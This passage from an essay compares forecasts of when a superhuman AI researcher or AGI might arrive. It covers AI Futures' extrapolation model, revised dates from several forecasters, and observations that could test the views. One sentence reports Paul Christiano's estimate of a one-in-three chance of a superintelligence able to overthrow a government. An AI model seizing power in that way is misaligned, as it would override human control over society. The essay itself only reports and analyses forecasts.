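Assumptions about new ideas probably explain part of the remaining gap. AI Futures mostly extrapolates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how many times as fast programmers work with AI, subtracts 1, and projects the growth of the result. If programmers work three times as fast with AI, the result is 2. If that doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after six months and nine times as fast after a year. The calculation has no variable for a missing idea, and it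 assumes that the ideas the trend needs will keep arriving at the pace that produced the trend so far.

Alexander leaves some room for later dates, partly because AI might need continual learning and written notes might not be able to replace it. LeCun thinks general AI needs a different design, but the argument against language models doesn't by itself imply a date. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

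If two missing ideas were the only obstacle, each forecast would imply an average time for finding each idea. In the earlier model, a median wait of 10 years means that each idea takes about eight years on average. The expert panel's median of 2050 would mean nearly 20 years for each. Even odds of finding both by the end of 2027 would require an average of less than a year for each. These forecasters don't reason this way themselves, but anyone who shares the earliest forecast has to believe either that no major idea is missing or that AI will find the missing ones extremely quickly.

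Forecasters also change their dates a lot. AI Futures published its 2027 scenario in April 2025. That December, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own estimate to around 2030. By August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the group names METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason. That report's weaknesses, including the missing evidence, therefore weaken the new forecast too.

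Others read the same report more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks people who were surprised by METR's result should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Zvi also reports, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down.

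In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Carlini, a computer security researcher, argues for very wide margins of error. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if, in three to five years, language models could do most economically useful mental work better than experts, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways. Both outcomes are still possible by 2030, when his forecast period ends.

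### Observations that would separate the views

The AI Futures forecast is useful partly because it can soon be tested. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on one view and a 10% chance on another, and a reader finds the two views equally plausible. If it arrives by then, the odds become 7 to 1 in favour of the first view. If it doesn't, they become 3 to 1 in favour of the second. But the 70% applies only if development continues at full speed. If companies or governments slow it down, a missed date will be only weak evidence that deep learning lacks necessary ideas.

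We may get an earlier answer from data on ordinary work. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by extrapolation. If the gap between actual and predicted growth closes once companies give the systems better instructions and tools, the systems probably lacked information. If it keeps growing despite those improvements, a missing capacity becomes a more likely explanation.

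AI companies could also help forecasters by recording whether a person or an AI system first proposed each change that improved their models, and whether the change adjusted an existing method or introduced a new one. If AI systems began to supply the important new methods, a missing idea would be a much weaker reason to expect delay. If they sped up everything else while people still supplied those methods, Benson-Tilsen's limit of about two would look more convincing.

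Mathematics may provide such a case sooner. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi says that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm the result, it will be very hard to argue that AI systems can only help with routine problems. It would still matter who supplied the main ideas and whether any of them was a new concept.
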